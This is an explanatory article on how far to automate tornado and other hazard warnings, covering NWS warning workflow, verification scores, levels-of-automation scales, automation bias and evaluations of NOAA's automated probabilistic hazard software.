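# How much to automate expert warning decisions, and how to keep human control

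## What a warning decision involves and what levels of automation are

A warning is a message telling specific people that a specific danger will probably reach them soon, sent while they can still act. Weather forecasters, seismologists, hospital staff, air traffic controllers and the crews who watch for missile launches all issue warnings. Software now does some of the work in all these jobs. It can detect a threat in sensor data, estimate how likely it is, and draft or send the warning.

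Researchers use "level of automation" to describe how much of a task the machine does and how much say the person keeps, on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. Human control is the expert's actual ability to understand, change, stop or replace what the machine does in the time available. For example, a forecaster who has only four seconds to approve the machine's output has a formal say but almost no control.

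Tornado warnings in the United States illustrate the parts of a warning decision well because one forecaster at one workstation can complete every part in a few minutes.

### From radar scan to public alert

The National Weather Service, the federal forecasting agency, issues tornado warnings from local offices, each responsible for its own group of counties. The work starts with collecting data. A national network of Doppler radars mainly measures how strongly rain and hail reflect the beam and how fast they are moving towards or away from the radar. Satellites, weather models and volunteer spotters provide more data.

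Forecasters then interpret the data. A dangerous circulation appears on the screen as air moving towards the radar right beside air moving away from it. Forecasters recognise such patterns from experience or by following a step-by-step procedure learned in training. In the 1990s programmers turned some of those procedures into algorithms that search each scan for hail, rotating updraughts (mesocyclones) and tornado signatures. According to *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018), forecasters have traditionally used these algorithms as safety nets, looking at a storm again after an alert if they have time.

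The forecaster now decides whether to warn. For severe thunderstorms, the National Weather Service's *WFO Severe Weather Products Specification* (2023) sets the threshold at gusts of 50 knots (58 mph) or hail one inch across. A tornado warning is based on radar evidence or a spotter's report. When radar is the only evidence, the forecaster must judge whether rotation aloft will produce a tornado.

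The forecaster next draws the area the warning will cover. Warnings covered whole counties until October 1, 2007, when the National Weather Service switched to polygons that follow the threat, according to its *Storm-Based Warnings Training*. *Storm-Based Warning Fundamentals*, an agency course for new warning forecasters, explains how to draw the polygons in a program named WarnGen. The forecaster drags a dot onto the centre of the circulation and tracks it to get the storm's speed and direction. WarnGen then projects the storm forward at that same speed and direction. The forecaster widens the far end of the polygon, because the error in any projection grows with time, and extends the right-hand side if the storm is a supercell (a long-lived rotating thunderstorm) likely to veer right.

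WarnGen also automates a small decision here, dropping a county from the warning if the polygon covers less than a locally set percentage of it. A forecaster who wants to include that county must redraw the polygon before sending the warning, because forecasters can correct a warning's wording afterward, but not its shape.

The forecaster mostly selects the text of a warning instead of writing it. A severe thunderstorm warning gives, in a fixed order, the place, the expiry time, the storm's position and motion, the hazard, the source of the information, the expected impact, the towns in the path, and advice on what to do. Choosing a wind speed or hail size adds standard sentences about damage. If the stated motion is wrong by more than 10 mph or 45 degrees, the National Weather Service wants the forecaster to fix the track in WarnGen instead of typing over the words, so that the text still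 matches the coded line that computers read. For the most destructive storms, the forecaster adds by hand, in capitals, the names of up to three places in greatest danger. Tornado warnings have their own damage categories.

Sending a warning takes a click, and other people and machines then pass it on. A line at the top of the warning can request activation of the Emergency Alert System, which interrupts radio and television. Broadcasters also break into programmes, and local emergency managers decide whether to sound sirens.

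The forecaster updates the warning as the storm moves. Severe thunderstorm warnings run for 30 to 60 minutes, and when one includes predicted arrival times for named places, the agency wants an update roughly every 15 minutes. Updates usually remove the area the storm has already passed, but not when a second storm is following, because people there would be taken out of the warning and then put back in. If the storm outlasts the warning, the forecaster needs to issue a new one that overlaps the old. If the danger passes early, the forecaster cancels the warning. Otherwise it expires as scheduled.

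### Rare events and two kinds of error

None of these steps is especially hard alone, but they are hard to do within minutes, on ambiguous evidence, for an event that usually does not happen. Most storms that look threatening produce no tornado, so even forecasters who rarely warn for a harmless storm can issue more false alarms than correct warnings. In an invented example, an office examines 1,000 rotating storms, 50 of which produce a tornado. Its forecasters warn for 80% of the tornadic storms and 10% of the harmless ones, which gives 40 correct warnings and 95 false alarms.

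| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 hits | 95 false alarms |
| No warning | 10 misses | 855 correct silences |

The probability of detection (POD) is the share of actual events that had a warning, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. The success ratio is the share of warnings followed by an event, here 40 of 135, or about 0.30. The false alarm ratio is one minus the success ratio, here about 0.70. The forecasters were wrong about only one harmless storm in ten, but because harmless storms outnumber the others nineteen to one, about seven in ten of their warnings were false.

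Counting the percentage of correct decisions would be useless here. This office is right 89.5% of the time, and an office that never warned anybody would be right 95% of the time. Forecasters therefore use the critical success index (CSI), which leaves out the correct silences and divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms: 40 of 145, or about 0.28. The three measures are tied together by

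1/CSI = 1/POD + 1/(success ratio) − 1,

so a high CSI requires both of the others to be high.

Suppose the same forecasters become more cautious about warning. They catch 30 tornadoes, miss 20, and issue 30 false alarms. POD falls to 0.60, the success ratio rises to 0.50, and CSI rises to 0.375. The office may not have improved, though, because ten more tornadoes have arrived without warning. CSI gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, which few people would do. A miss can kill people who would have taken shelter, while a false alarm stops work, empties classrooms and may make people slower to respond next time.

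Lead time, the interval between the issue of a warning and the arrival of the hazard, trades off against accuracy. A warning issued at 5:02 for a tornado that arrives at 5:15 has a lead time of 13 minutes. Waiting for one more radar scan might settle whether to warn, but it would shorten the lead time. An office's average lead time also depends on how it treats misses, because counting each as zero minutes gives a lower average than leaving them out. The National Weather Service trains its forecasters to seek the longest reasonable lead time with the smallest false alarm area, and leaves them to decide how to balance the two.

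### The ten-level scale

The usual vocabulary for dividing such work between person and machine comes from research on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways of operating these vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They were interested in supervisory control, where a person instructs a partly autonomous machine, watches it work and steps in when necessary. Their report included a ten-step list of ways to share a decision. The table below shows the list as reprinted by Shneiderman (2020) in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, where he objects that it treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. The right-hand column applies the list to an imaginary tornado-warning system.

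| Level | What the computer does | Applied to a tornado warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The forecaster makes every decision and types every word |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Software lists every storm with rotation |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few | Software lists the three most threatening |
| 4 | Recommends one | Software recommends a warning for one storm |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person agrees | The warning goes out when the forecaster approves it |
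| 6 | Acts after a limited time unless the person vetoes | The warning goes out in 60 seconds unless the forecaster stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The forecaster gets a notice of each warning sent |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The forecaster has to look in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it selects to | The software notifies the forecaster of some warnings only |
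| 10 | Acts alone and disregards the person | The forecaster has no part |

The largest change on the list falls between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, called approval, a warning goes out only if a person agrees. At level 6, called veto, it goes out unless a person stops it. The screen might look almost the same at both levels, but not responding has the opposite effect. If the forecaster is on the telephone when a proposal appears, a correct warning will be late or missed under approval, and a wrong one will go out as a false alarm under veto. From level 7 upwards the machine acts without waiting for anyone, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much the person finds out afterwards.

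### Four functions, rated separately

No single line of that table describes a tornado warning, because the radar scans automatically while a person decides whether to warn. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by rating four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision. Each function can have a high or low level of automation regardless of the others.

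| Function | Steps of the warning | Current US practice | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collect data | Radars and satellites run unattended; spotters phone in reports | High |
| Analysing information | Interpret data; project the storm's path | Algorithms flag rotation and WarnGen extrapolates motion; the forecaster checks both against the raw scans | Middling |
| Deciding | Warn or not; settle the area; extend, trim or cancel | The forecaster decides | Low |
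| Acting | Write the text, code it, send it | WarnGen assembles the message from the forecaster's selections and sends it on command | Fairly high |

The ratings are approximate, and drawing the area doesn't fit in a single row. It combines analysis, such as working out where the storm will be in half an hour, with decisions, such as including a town just outside the projected path, and the forecaster does both in the same mouse movement. The scheme is still useful because it splits "should we automate tornado warnings?" into four questions that can have different answers.

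Parasuraman and colleagues also observe that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, WarnGen's county rule saves the forecaster from deciding about every sliver of land at the polygon's edge, but the forecaster must then notice when the program has removed a sliver that matters.

### Four levels for storm forecasters

Researchers have built a shorter scale for storms and tried it with working forecasters in a US government testbed in Oklahoma. The forecasters produced probabilistic hazard information (PHI), a frequently updated map of the probability that a storm will bring a given hazard to each place on its projected path. The map's basic unit is an object, an outline around a hazard area with a speed, a direction and a probability. Software projects the object forward to make the map.

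A machine can make a first guess, a draft that the expert may accept, edit or discard. For severe thunderstorms, the testbed used ProbSevere, a statistical model that combines radar, satellite and weather-model data to estimate how likely a developing storm is to become severe. It outlines storms and updates the outlines about every two minutes. The forecaster can override an outline's shape and position, its speed and direction, the uncertainty in its motion, the trend in the storm's probability, and the accompanying discussion text. Karstens and colleagues define four levels of automation according to how much of this the forecaster takes over.

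| Level | Outline of the hazard area | Motion, probability and text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual forecast | The forecaster draws and maintains it | The forecaster supplies them |
| 2. Forecaster-drawn area | The forecaster draws and maintains it | The machine supplies a first guess; the forecaster keeps or overrides each item |
| 3. Machine-drawn area | The machine draws it and moves it with the storm | As in level 2 |
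| 4. Automated forecast | The machine draws it and moves it with the storm | The machine supplies them |

Karstens and colleagues call level 2 "forecaster geometry" and level 3 "automated geometry". In later versions of the software, a single checkbox set whether the forecaster or the software controlled the outline. The scale is built around this choice because it affects how forecasters spend their time. If they draw the outlines themselves, they must keep redrawing them as the storms move, for every storm on the screen, which leaves less time for the radar data or the text.

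Karstens and colleagues based the four levels on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 list, but the level numbers do not match. The 1978 levels describe who has the final say, while the storm levels describe who makes which part of the forecast. Even the automated forecast left the most serious decision to a person. From 2016, the software labelled each ProbSevere object an advisory, a lesser product, until a forecaster raised it to a warning.

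Tornado forecasts stayed at level 1. In 2015 the software generated first-guess tornado objects from radar measurements of rotation, but it generated far too many. Forecasters ended up deleting them and starting again, and recommended that people keep drawing tornado objects by hand. This is usually manageable because a forecaster can maintain four or five objects manually. Karstens and colleagues cite an analysis in which the peak number of tornado warnings in force at once in an office's area was no more than four or five in about 93% to 97% of cases. The analysis included only storms that received a warning, though, and a system that also mapped weaker hazards would have many more objects to maintain.

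### What automation does to the person watching

All of these scales describe the division of work. Three further terms describe the state of the person who does the remaining part.

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. A forecaster may see that a circulation has tightened since the last scan, understand that the storm is drawing in warm, moist air and could produce a tornado, and expect it to reach the next town at about twenty past the hour. Someone can reach the first level without reaching the others. People who work with software also need to be aware of the software itself. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024) argue in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* that people can oversee an AI system only as far as they perceive,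 understand and predict how it processes information. A forecaster needs to know, for example, that a tracking algorithm tends to lose a storm that merges with its neighbour.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on its lack of an alert, despite contrary evidence. If an algorithm flags a harmless storm, a forecaster may issue a false alarm even though the scans don't support a warning. A forecaster who relies on the algorithm to catch dangerous storms may stop examining those it hasn't flagged, and miss one. This second error is harder to notice because there is no bad recommendation to point to afterwards. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore correct advice. Karstens and colleagues report that forecasters tend to distrust automated guidance, partly because they have seen it make false detections.

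The out-of-the-loop problem is that people perform more slowly or less well when they take over a task that a machine had been doing. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) measured something related in a simulated combat task. Pilots' tracking was least accurate when they did everything manually, so automation helped. But they responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they released the weapon than when the computer did the whole job. This is evidence about attention during automated operation, and only indirect evidence about taking over after a failure. *Automation*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors standard, claims more broadly that people cannot stay aware of a system passively. It says less involvement may slow their responses in an emergency and, over the years, cause them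 to lose skill.

Bainbridge (1983) found it ironic that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. This is because designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. For example, a forecaster who has let the machine follow twenty ordinary storms all afternoon will have to take over the one that splits in two.

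## Measuring what the machine, the expert and the two together can do

Before a forecast office automates part of a warning decision, it needs to score the software running unattended, forecasters working alone, and forecasters working with the software, using the same storms and scoring rule for all three. Forecasters see the software's output only in the third test, where they may use or ignore it. Each storm needs different forecasters in the second and third tests, because what someone learns from forecasting a storm once would affect their second forecast.

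Many trials measure only two of the three scores, which can mislead. In an invented example, forecasters have a CSI of 0.30 without the software and 0.36 with it, while the software alone would score 0.42. A trial that measured only the first two would show a gain of a fifth, but would miss that the forecasters achieved only half the gain that using the software alone would have brought. Comparing only the machine with the unaided expert can also mislead, because the office may not intend to use either alone.

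The expert's score also depends on how busy the expert is. Someone who beats the software while following four storms may not beat it while following twenty, so the trial has to include the workload the office expects on a bad day.

### The pair against the better partner

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation. A g of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

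People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two partners working alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, the experimenters would have got better results by using only the stronger partner.

The average combines two opposite results. Where people alone were better than the AI alone, the pair beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments on different tasks, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was equally accurate on each task. The last column below is an added calculation of what an ideal judge could achieve.

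| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Ideal choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The ideal judge always believes whichever partner is right, so it fails only when both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on about 12% of the hotel reviews (0.45 × 0.27). The participants fell 19 points short of the ideal on reviews but only 5 points short on birds. To explain the difference, Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine.

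Deciding whether to warn is a choice from a fixed set of options, and on such tasks the human-AI pair did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.27. Writing the warning text is closer to what Vaccaro and colleagues call a creation task, where the pair did better by 0.19, although that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, so an office can't assume that forecasters will learn when to overrule the software from a probability on the screen.

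The average has important limitations. Results varied enormously between experiments, and chance explains very little of the variation. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, and only three experiments assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the job in advance. The analysis also leaves out tasks that either the person or the machine can't do alone, which arguably include updating the probabilities of forty storms every two minutes.

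### How the storm software arrives at a probability

For severe storms, the machine-alone score comes from *Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information* (Calhoun, Satrio and colleagues, 2025), a technical report by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the National Weather Service's parent agency. The report describes a system that makes PHI without a forecaster. It outputs a plume, a strip of probabilities extending ahead of the storm along its projected path. Forecasters at selected offices could display the plumes during real events.

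The plumes for severe thunderstorms start from version 3 of ProbSevere, the model that supplied first guesses in the Oklahoma testbed. It uses lightning, radar, satellite and weather-model data. It consists of gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series of simple branching rules, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. ProbSevere gives separate probabilities for hail, wind and a tornado in the next hour, as well as the probability that at least one of them will occur, which is the one the plumes use.

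The tornado plumes start from the Tornado Probability Algorithm (TORP). It searches the lowest radar scan for azimuthal shear, a sideways change in the speed of the air towards or away from the radar. Wherever the shear exceeds 0.006 per second, or 6 metres per second over one kilometre, TORP collects other radar measurements within 2.5 kilometres and adds information about the nearby atmosphere. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, turns these data into a tornado probability.

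To make a plume, the system needs a place and a direction as well as a probability. It fits an ellipse to each severe storm and draws a circle of 7.5 kilometres' radius around each tornado detection. It smooths the storm's past movement, then carries the shape forward minute by minute, for an hour for severe storms and half an hour for tornadoes. The shape grows as it moves, to allow for error in the speed and direction. The probability fades to zero by the end of the period whether or not the storm is likely to weaken, so a low probability 50 minutes ahead is partly a result of how the developers built the plume.

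Filters then remove suspicious tornado detections. The system normally drops any detection that has never reached 30%, and any more than 160 kilometres from the radar unless it exceeds 60%. It also removes echoes that look like wind farms. The machine-alone score therefore reflects detection, tracking and filtering together, and a fault in any of them can spoil the forecast. About three-quarters of forecasters' complaints about the severe plumes concerned motion. One forecaster in Kansas saw plumes pointing directly opposite to the storms' average movement.

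The developers kept fixing such faults during the trial. For instance, they replaced the weather model that supplied the first estimate of a storm's motion, and they let the system give new detections the motion of established storms nearby. The published scores therefore average over several versions of the system, and the latest version may perform better than those scores.

### Two years of automated forecasts

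The evaluation began on June 1, 2023, and by April 30, 2025 it had covered 2,125,033 severe predictions for 163,092 storms and 282,436 tornado predictions for 48,960 circulations. The number of storms is a better measure of the size of the evidence than the number of predictions, because each severe storm contributed about 13 predictions on average, made two minutes apart, and consecutive predictions for the same storm are nearly identical.

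Calhoun and colleagues score a probability as if it were a warning by setting a threshold and treating any probability that reaches it as a "yes". They then count reports of severe weather within 5 kilometres and 60 minutes of the plume, and reports of tornadoes within slightly over 10 kilometres and 30 minutes.

Repeating this at many thresholds gives a curve on a performance diagram, which plots POD against success ratio. A low threshold catches most events but raises many false alarms, so its point lies towards the upper left. Raising the threshold usually moves the point down and to the right. Performance is best in the upper right corner, where CSI reaches 1.

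CSI was highest at thresholds between 30% and 60% for severe storms, and at 50% and above for tornadoes. Calhoun and colleagues propose using the severe-storm result to set a default for a future tool that would recommend warnings to forecasters.

They also checked reliability, meaning that events should follow about 40% of the forecasts that give a 40% chance. The severe probabilities were too low below 20% and increasingly too high further up the scale. The tornado probabilities were too high throughout, an error known as over-forecasting. These errors matter little to a forecaster who uses the plumes only to rank storms, but they matter a great deal to an emergency manager who takes the number literally or an office that wants the software to send a warning at 50%.

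Most forecasters said they preferred probabilities that were too high to ones that were too low, because a high number at least makes them look at the storm. One liked the tornado plumes "a little hot", though not so hot that people would stop believing them. In testbed experiments between 2021 and 2024, forecasters typically issued tornado warnings at probabilities of 25% to 60% and severe thunderstorm warnings at 40% to 75%. They accepted lower probabilities for tornadoes, presumably because missing a tornado is worse than missing a severe thunderstorm.

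Calhoun and colleagues also put official warnings from the same period on the diagram. Official warnings are yes-or-no decisions, so they appear as one point for severe thunderstorms and one for tornadoes, beside the software's two curves. If a point lies above and to the right of its curve, forecasters did better than the software could have at any threshold. If it lies below and to the left, some threshold would have beaten them on both POD and success ratio. Calhoun and colleagues give no scores for the two points and don't discuss how far they lie from the curves, so readers can compare them only by eye.

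Even a precise comparison would give only two of the three scores, because the diagram has no point for the expert alone. The forecasters who issued those warnings had radar algorithms on their screens, and some also had the plumes, so their results belong under "expert with machine".

### Choosing a threshold in North Dakota

On the night of June 27–28, 2025, a line of rotating storms crossed North Dakota and produced several tornadoes. The tornado plumes performed well. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% lowered POD from 0.85 to 0.53 and raised the success ratio from 0.45 to 0.67. CSI was 0.42 at both thresholds, so choosing between them takes more than finding the highest CSI.

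Suppose there are 100 events. With a threshold of 80%, the software catches 85 of them. Those 85 hits are 45% of its warnings, so it issues about 189 warnings (85 ÷ 0.45), of which about 104 are false. With a threshold of 90%, the same calculation gives 53 hits and about 26 false alarms.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85 | 15 | 104 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 53 | 47 | 26 | 0.42 |
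| Effect of choosing 80% | 32 more | 32 fewer | 78 more | None |

Choosing 80% avoids 32 misses at the price of about 78 extra false alarms. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, the lower threshold is better when

32 × M > 78 × F, or M/F > 2.4.

Anyone who thinks missing a tornado is at least three times as bad as a false alarm should choose 80%, while someone who thinks they are equally bad should choose 90%. Forecasters can't work out this ratio from meteorology alone, because it depends on how each kind of error affects the public.

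Only 32 of the 110 extra warnings (29%) are correct, whereas the success ratio for all warnings at the 80% threshold is 45%. An office considering a lower threshold should look at the success ratio of the warnings it would add, because the overall ratio includes the easy cases that it would have warned for anyway.

The calculation simplifies the scoring used by Calhoun and colleagues. They count a tornado report minute by minute and make a new prediction every two minutes, so their hits and false alarms don't correspond to whole tornadoes and whole warnings. One long-lived tornado or persistent false detection can strongly affect the scores, which also rest on preliminary storm reports from a single night. The ratio of 2.4 illustrates the method but isn't a suitable basis for national policy.

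A threshold that works well on one day may work badly on another. Results were very different for Hurricane Beryl, which reached Texas on July 8, 2024 and produced at least 65 tornadoes.

| Period | Best thresholds, severe plumes | Best thresholds, tornado plumes |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 to April 2025 | 30–60% | 50% and above |
| Hurricane Beryl, July 2024 | 20–30% (CSI 0.18–0.19) | 60–70% (CSI 0.33–0.35) |
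| North Dakota, June 2025 | 70% (CSI 0.51) | 80–100% (CSI 0.40–0.44) |

In North Dakota, an office could have raised the severe threshold to 70% with little loss of detection. Below that level, the probability of detection (POD) stayed between 0.80 and 0.85 while the success ratio climbed from 0.24 to 0.58. During Hurricane Beryl, raising the threshold above 30% made both POD and the success ratio worse, and few severe plumes exceeded even 10%. Calhoun and colleagues think that the model may not suit hurricanes, or that people with flooded houses had more urgent things to do than report hail and gusts.

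### Forecasters with and without the software

Evidence on what people add is much more limited. *Findings from the 2014 Hazardous Weather Testbed Probabilistic Hazard Information Experiment* (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2014) describes an early comparison in the Oklahoma testbed. Six forecasters took part, two in each of three weeks. They worked on a control case with WarnGen and on a test case with a prototype for making PHI.

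Karstens and colleagues' journal article on the experiment, *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather* (2015), covers two severe hail events. The forecasters' probabilities were more skilful than ordinary warnings, and they were reliable at the low end of the scale. Raising the probability threshold for a warning reduced the area under false alarm but worsened the traditional scores. Part of that worsening comes from how the scores are calculated. If a forecaster gives a storm a 30% chance of hail and the threshold is 50%, the forecast counts as no warning. If hail then falls, the forecast is scored as a miss, even if exactly 30% of the storms given a 30% chance produce hail.

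The software's own probabilities also did better than the forecasters' on some measures and worse on others. In their later account of the testbed, Karstens and colleagues report that in 2015 automated PHI could be more reliable and produce a smaller false-alarm area, but had lower verification scores than forecasts made by people. Reliability matters most if the public will see a map of probabilities, while POD and the success ratio matter most for deciding whether to sound a siren. Emergency managers in the testbed still relied on yes-or-no warnings for that decision. Two hail events and six forecasters are too few to show whether people or software do better on either count.

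Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, compared people with and without machine-learning guidance in a larger trial in spring 2022. They randomly assigned participants to two groups and switched them between groups during the week. Each group had two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six others, mostly researchers and meteorologists from outside the agency. Both groups could use the Warn-on-Forecast System, an experimental set of short-range weather-model forecasts updated every half-hour. One group also saw probabilities that a machine-learning model had derived from those forecasts.

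Participants drew hourly maps of the chance of hail, damaging wind and tornadoes, on time scales between those of a storm watch and a warning. Flora and colleagues measured the area under each group's curve on a performance diagram. Among National Weather Service forecasters, the guidance raised this area by 20% to 25% for hail and wind. It raised the area by more than 50% for tornadoes, but Flora and colleagues advise caution because the trial period had only 70 tornado reports. With the guidance, the other participants' combined forecast was about as good as, or better than, the professionals' forecasts without it.

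On May 3 the experts without the guidance badly underestimated a wind event. Those who had it drew an area nearly ten times larger, which included a part of Ohio where the raw weather-model output contained only a weak signal. On May 26, by contrast, the experts without guidance marked an area six times larger, while one of those with it drew a small area that fitted the reports well. So the guidance didn't simply make everyone's warnings larger or smaller.

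The participants' own opinions reflected only part of the benefit. Most people with the guidance said it had helped their confidence, and participants who reviewed the maps the next day gave significantly higher ratings to the maps experts had made with the guidance. But the two groups' confidence ratings didn't differ significantly, and the people with the guidance said they had looked at more products, not fewer. An office that compared only the confidence ratings would have missed the improvement. Only an honour system kept the control group away from the guidance, and any cheating would have made the measured benefit too small. The participants had also volunteered, and enthusiasm for new tools might have made the benefit larger than it would be in an ordinary office.

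A trial with these two groups tests whether the guidance helps people, but not whether people improve on the guidance. Testing that would require scoring the machine's unedited probabilities on the same maps.

Consistency is another benefit that accuracy scores may not capture. Calhoun and colleagues recall that in early experiments, when forecasters estimated the probabilities themselves, they often gave different numbers for the same storm. When they start from a machine's first guess, they differ much less. Neighbouring offices are easier for the public to follow when they agree. But forecasters who start from the same number can all be wrong together, so agreement should never replace an accuracy score.

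### Errors in the record

All these scores compare a forecast with a list of reported events, and the list is incomplete. Hail that falls on an empty field at night usually goes unreported. If the software or the forecaster warned of it, that correct warning is counted as a false alarm.

Suppose witnesses report 70% of events, whether or not the office warned of them, and half of the office's warnings are correct. Its measured success ratio will be 0.35 instead of 0.50. Its probability of detection (POD) won't change, because the unreported events drop out of both the hits and the misses. Two equally skilled offices can therefore have different measured success ratios just because more people live in one office's area.

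Real warnings follow a similar pattern. In *Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) examined warnings from 2018 and found a lower success ratio in sparsely populated places. They take this as evidence that population influences forecasters' decisions. Forecasters may well be more selective about warning cities, but having fewer people in the countryside to report tornadoes would produce the same pattern, and the ratio alone can't separate the two explanations.

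Radar estimates of hail size could fill some of the gaps, and Calhoun and colleagues suggest investigating that. But ProbSevere already uses the radar estimate of hail size as an input. Scoring the model against the same estimate would partly measure how well its output matches its own input, and forecasters who rely on other evidence would look worse by comparison.

Uneven reporting can also favour whoever issued the warning, because staff who have just warned a county have more reason to phone people there and ask what fell than to phone the county next door. Suppose an office warns for 60 of 100 events and learns about 90% of the events it warned for, but only half of the others. It will record 54 hits and 20 misses, giving a POD of 0.73 when the true value is 0.60.

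This is a particular problem when comparing forecasters with software. If the software flags a storm and the forecaster doesn't warn, nobody calls people in the area to ask about hail, and the flag probably counts as a false alarm. Somebody does call when the forecaster warns for a storm the software ignored, and any hail reported then counts as a miss for the software. For a fair test, researchers have to search equally hard for hail in both cases, for example by sending the same survey to people under every storm above a certain strength.

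Choosing storms because forecasters warned for them creates a similar problem. Holiday and colleagues looked up the TORP value at or shortly before each tornado warning and suggest a threshold of 30% to 40%, lower than the 50% and above at which the plumes had their best CSI. Values from warned storms can help an office sort good warnings from bad ones, but they don't show how many harmless storms had the same value and correctly received no warning. Software running by itself would have to judge all of those storms too.

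### What averages conceal

Calhoun and colleagues' two-year scores for automated PHI leave out periods with errors, slowdowns or downtime. That is reasonable for judging the quality of the probabilities, but it makes the scores less useful for deciding how much to depend on the system. The severe system normally processes every storm with a probability of at least 5%, but raises that cut-off when the computers can't keep up. The scores exclude those periods, and widespread storms are one of their causes. The excluded hours therefore probably include some when forecasters were busiest and would most have wanted help. An office needs a separate record of how often the software fails and what the weather is like when it does.

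Official warning statistics have similar problems. In July 2025, the inspector general of the Commerce Department, which includes NOAA, published a review of tornado warnings. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (2025) found that since fiscal year 2011 the National Weather Service had met its goal for the false alarm ratio in 9 of the last 12 years but had consistently fallen short of its goals for probability of detection and lead time.

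IDA, a non-profit organisation that runs federal research centres, did the research, so its summary isn't independent confirmation. The pattern would fit an agency that has become more reluctant to issue warnings, because fewer false alarms usually mean more misses. It would also fit if some targets were harder to meet than others. Meeting or missing a target is little evidence of skill unless the reader knows how demanding the target was.

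The lead-time goal is also flawed because the reported average can rise without forecasters doing anything differently. IDA's *Tracking Tornado Forecasting and Warning Performance* (2025) points out that it rises when a tornado lasts longer, even if the time between the warning and the touchdown stays the same. This happens because lead time is averaged over every minute of the tornado's life. Suppose a warning goes out at 5:00 and a tornado touches down at 5:10. If it disappears at once, the lead time is 10 minutes. If it stays on the ground until 5:30, notice ranges from 10 minutes at the start of the path to 30 at the end, and the average is 20.

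A year with several long-lived tornadoes could therefore make new software look as if it had doubled the warning time. Reporting the warning time before first touchdown would avoid this, as would showing the full range of warning times, including tornadoes that arrived with no warning. IDA also found that NOAA has no outcome measures tied to deaths and economic losses, and recommends that it consider adopting some. Such measures would be noisy from year to year, because one tornado in a city can do more harm than dozens in open country, but they would be closer to the purpose of warnings.

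National averages also hide differences between local offices. IDA found that performance varied widely even among offices with similar amounts of tornado activity, and it calls for research into the causes. This variation may matter more for automation than the average does. Software that matches the national average could clearly improve warnings at a weak office but make them worse at a strong one. The findings of Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that forecasters at weak and strong offices would also differ in how well they judged when to overrule the software.

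## Choosing a level for each part of the job

Accuracy scores show whether forecasters, software or the two together do a task best, but they aren't enough to decide how much of it to automate. The most accurate person may be too slow, and software that is accurate on average may fail when nobody has time to correct it. An office therefore has to set a separate level of automation for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. It is best to consider the available time first, because it can rule out some levels immediately.

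### How long a person has to look

The warning time available is the interval between the first detectable sign of danger and the danger's arrival at a particular place. Detection, human review and delivery each use part of it, and people can protect themselves only in what remains:

time to act = warning time available − detection − human review − delivery

Rearranging this gives the longest review an office can afford:

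longest review = warning time available − detection − delivery − time people need to act

The table shows how this works for three hazards. The figures below the first row are invented, and an office would replace them with its own measurements.

| | Earthquake | Tornado | River flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time available | 10 seconds | 12 minutes | 12 hours |
| Detection | 4 seconds | 2 minutes | 1 hour |
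| Delivery | 3 seconds | 1 minute | 30 minutes |
| Time people need to act | 3 seconds | 5 minutes | 6 hours |
| Longest human review | None | 4 minutes | 4 hours 30 minutes |

In the earthquake, detecting the shaking, sending the alert and getting under a table take up all ten seconds. If a seismologist spent 20 seconds checking the signal, the alert would arrive 17 seconds after the shaking. Even instant detection would free only four seconds for this check. Some earthquake systems therefore send alerts without human approval. People still decide when to warn, but they do so months earlier, by choosing the threshold that triggers an alert.

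The flood leaves enough time to compare several models, call someone beside the river and ask a colleague for a second opinion, so time pressure doesn't justify letting software decide. But a forecaster responsible for hundreds of river gauges may still need software to pick out the ones that are rising.

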